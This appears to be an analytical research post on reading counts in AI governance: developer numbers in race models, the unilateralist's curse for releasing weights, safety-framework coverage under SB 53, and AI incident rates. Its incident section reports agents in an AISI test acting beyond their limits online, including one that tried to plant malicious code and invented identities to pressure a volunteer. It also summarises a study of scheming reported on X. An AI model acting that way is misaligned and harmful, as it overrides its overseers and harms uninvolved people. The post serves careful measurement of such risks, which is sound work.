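A count of developers supplies only n, one of the model's inputs. n is best taken as the number of developers with a realistic chance of leading, perhaps the two to six within six months of the best model, rather than the 13 that have probably passed 10^25 operations. Nobody has measured enmity or μ, which the model also needs, for real companies. In the table, going from two teams to five can raise the risk by as much as 60 points or lower it by nearly two, so the number of developers alone can't show whether the race is getting more dangerous.

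Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to "encourage groups to merge". This is reasonable within their model, where every team has the same range of capability. But a real merger could produce a team far stronger than either original team. Its lead might let it take more safety precautions, but it would also have more power if it chose badly, which the model leaves out.

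### Unilateral action

Having more actors can raise the risk even if they aren't racing and all want the best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actions that any one member of a group can take alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was harmless.

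A modern equivalent would be publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the learned values that let anyone run it. Suppose N developers could do this, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this comes to 7.7% for 8 developers and 18.2% for 20. The chance of an error grows quickly with the number of actors when the harm is hard to judge. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each actor misjudges a harmful action about 16% of the time, so with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

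The formula assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, but developers read the same research, use similar safety tests and hire one another's staff. The chance of at least one error would stay at 1% if all 20 developers always erred together and rise to 20% if no two ever did, so the independent figure of 18.2% is near the top of the possible range. If the 20 formed five independent groups, each relying on a shared judgement, the chance would be 4.9%.

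The relevant count is the number of independent judgements, which may be well below the number of companies. But shared mistakes aren't reassuring, because if all 20 developers use the same test and it is wrong, they may all release a dangerous model at once.

Developers are also unlikely to be equally careful. If eight developers each have a 1% chance of error and a ninth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one errs is 17%, almost as high as with 20 careful developers. A regulator would learn more from finding the careless developer than from getting the number of developers exactly right.

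Developers that know about the problem can also correct for it by acting only when the benefits look clearly positive. With four actors and the error rate in the example above, the best cutoff that Bostrom and colleagues calculate would reduce the chance of the harmful action from 50% to about 9%, while an equally beneficial action would still go ahead 94% of the time. This works only if all four actors apply the cutoff.

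One objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasises this concession. The objection has some force for whistleblowing and unpopular research. It is weaker for model weights, because nobody can take them back once others have copied them.

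Even a few developers can fail to reach an agreement, though people sometimes infer from a small count that they should be able to. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, any one developer can block it, and the same formula applies. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good agreement, it fails 41% of the time. With three developers, the threshold in the Metaculus question on joint commitments, it fails 27% of the time.

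The United Nations Security Council has only five members with a veto, and in its early years the Soviet Union frequently used its veto to keep out new UN members. Many vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes, so the formula probably understates how often small groups fail. A count of five developers is good evidence that a meeting of them would be small, but not that it would produce an agreement.

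### Coverage

According to Brookings, much of SB 53 "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". A more specific version of this claim is that most frontier developers have a safety framework. The table shows whether that holds for several of the lists from earlier sections. The framework figures come mainly from METR's December 2025 page.

| Developers in the denominator | Number | With a framework | Share |
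|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly or probably above 10^26 operations | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Certainly or probably within six months of the best | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| On METR's list | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Certainly or probably above 10^25 operations | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| All candidates from the combined lists | 39 | 12 | 31% |

"Most" is true for the first three denominators and false for the other two. Nearly all of the largest developers have frameworks, but METR records none for several Chinese developers and smaller companies. Some of these may have an internal policy, so the lower shares measure only published frameworks.

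Of the companies on METR's own list, 60% have published a framework. But the list consists largely of companies that promised in Seoul to publish one, so the share mostly measures how many kept that promise. It rises to 70% if IBM's and Samsung's narrower documents also count.

Weighting developers by the number of models they made also changes the answer. Half of the developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations have a framework (six of 12), but those six made at least two-thirds of the models (22 of 33).

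A compiler must also find the developers without relying on their frameworks, which outsiders may be unable to do in California. If the list includes only companies with frameworks, the share with a framework will be 100% no matter how many companies ignore the law.

Brookings' figure of five to eight companies under SB 53 would be a poor denominator, because it looks more like a count of big AI companies than of companies that meet the legal test. Brookings also thought that no model had passed the law's compute threshold, and its examples include Microsoft, for which public evidence is inconclusive.

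Even with the right denominator, a signature shows only that a company made a promise. Six of the 20 companies on METR's list had not kept theirs. A published framework may also be vague, and the company may not follow it. Brookings asks whether the reports that SB 53 requires will contain useful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

Suppose all 20 companies had signed, 12 had published frameworks, 8 of those frameworks set specific limits, and 5 companies could show that they had checked those limits before their last release. Someone could then truthfully put coverage at 100%, 60%, 40% or 25%. Only the last figure is evidence of compliance, and obtaining it takes records of release decisions or an independent audit like those Illinois will require from 2028.

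### Incident rates

In August 2026 Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that deceptive actions by AI systems were "becoming more common in the real world". The evidence came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported the same July figure.

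Turning these counts into rates requires a denominator, such as the number of agents or tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had one in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of those runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

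The result combines very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8.2%** |

The 8.2% depends on how often AISI happened to run each model. If all seven models were weighted equally, the average would be about 3.4%.

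The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% for the overall rate, but it assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The count also depends on the unit. AISI catalogued 19 actions in the 10 runs and treated everything as a single security incident.

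The 8.2% rate applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The rate therefore can't be multiplied by the 50 million agents in Microsoft's registry to estimate that 4.1 million of them misbehave.

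Incidents in ordinary use, by contrast, happen under realistic conditions, but nobody knows the denominator. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how to find them. All three authors work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London organisation that runs the observatory. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's developer or user, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

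They collected 3.4 million posts from X that matched their search terms and included an image or a link to a chat. An AI model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger one scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

The count depends heavily on the cutoff. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the score for evidence that is clear but incomplete, minor or of doubtful credibility. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

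The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of agents, or more attention to good evidence, could explain part of it.

Use of agents was growing fast. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI rose sharply in early 2026, particularly for coding and other agent work, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Revenue is a crude measure of use, and that quarter covers only part of the study period. But if agent use had grown 3.3-fold, as revenue did, the 4.9-fold rise in incidents would be only about a 1.5-fold rise per unit of use.

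An invented example shows how reports can multiply while each task becomes safer:

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 80 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Share that someone notices and posts | 6.5% | 10% |
| **Reported incidents** | **65** | **320** |

Reports rise by a factor of 4.9, although the rate per task falls by a fifth. Total incidents more than triple, so society could still face more harm. Conversely, agents that became better at hiding their actions would produce fewer reports while becoming more dangerous.

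Publicity probably affects the number of reports as well. An incident enters the observatory's data only if someone notices it and it then appears on X, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in mid-July, which may have made people more likely to notice and post similar behaviour that month. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory expects its figures to be too low. They very likely are, but an undercount doesn't show whether the rate is rising.

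The July figure may also not be a record, or may be one only narrowly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, and "more than 300" could be slightly above or below that. The sharp rise from June also implies that the monthly number had fallen a long way between March and June, unless the observatory changed its method.

Other incident databases use different units. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single incident-monitor entry that covers all of the roughly 300 July cases. Incident 1,697 in the AI Incident Database is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This case belongs in a database of harm involving AI, but it is not evidence about whether agents disobey their users, because a person misused the tool.

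To get better evidence of a trend, AISI or another tester could repeat the same test on each new model, with the same tools and instructions. For evidence from ordinary use, developers could report how many agent sessions they ran and how many incidents they found, using a common definition. They could find these incidents by checking a random sample of sessions, which would include incidents that no user noticed.

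### What to report with a count

Anyone who publishes a count can prevent most of these misreadings by stating seven things with it. The table gives them for the count of 698 incidents in *Scheming in the wild*. People tend to omit the last one, although whoever made the count usually knows which wrong conclusion readers are likely to draw.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One incident, however many people posted about it |
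| Rule | A score of at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, outside experiments |
| Date | 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
| Frame | Posts on X that matched the search terms and had an image or a chat link |
| Range | 182 with a cutoff of 6; up to 895 if no two posts described the same event; no published margin of error |
| Known omissions | Incidents that nobody noticed, that nobody posted, or that appeared only on other sites |
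| Claim the count does not support | That the average agent became more likely to scheme |
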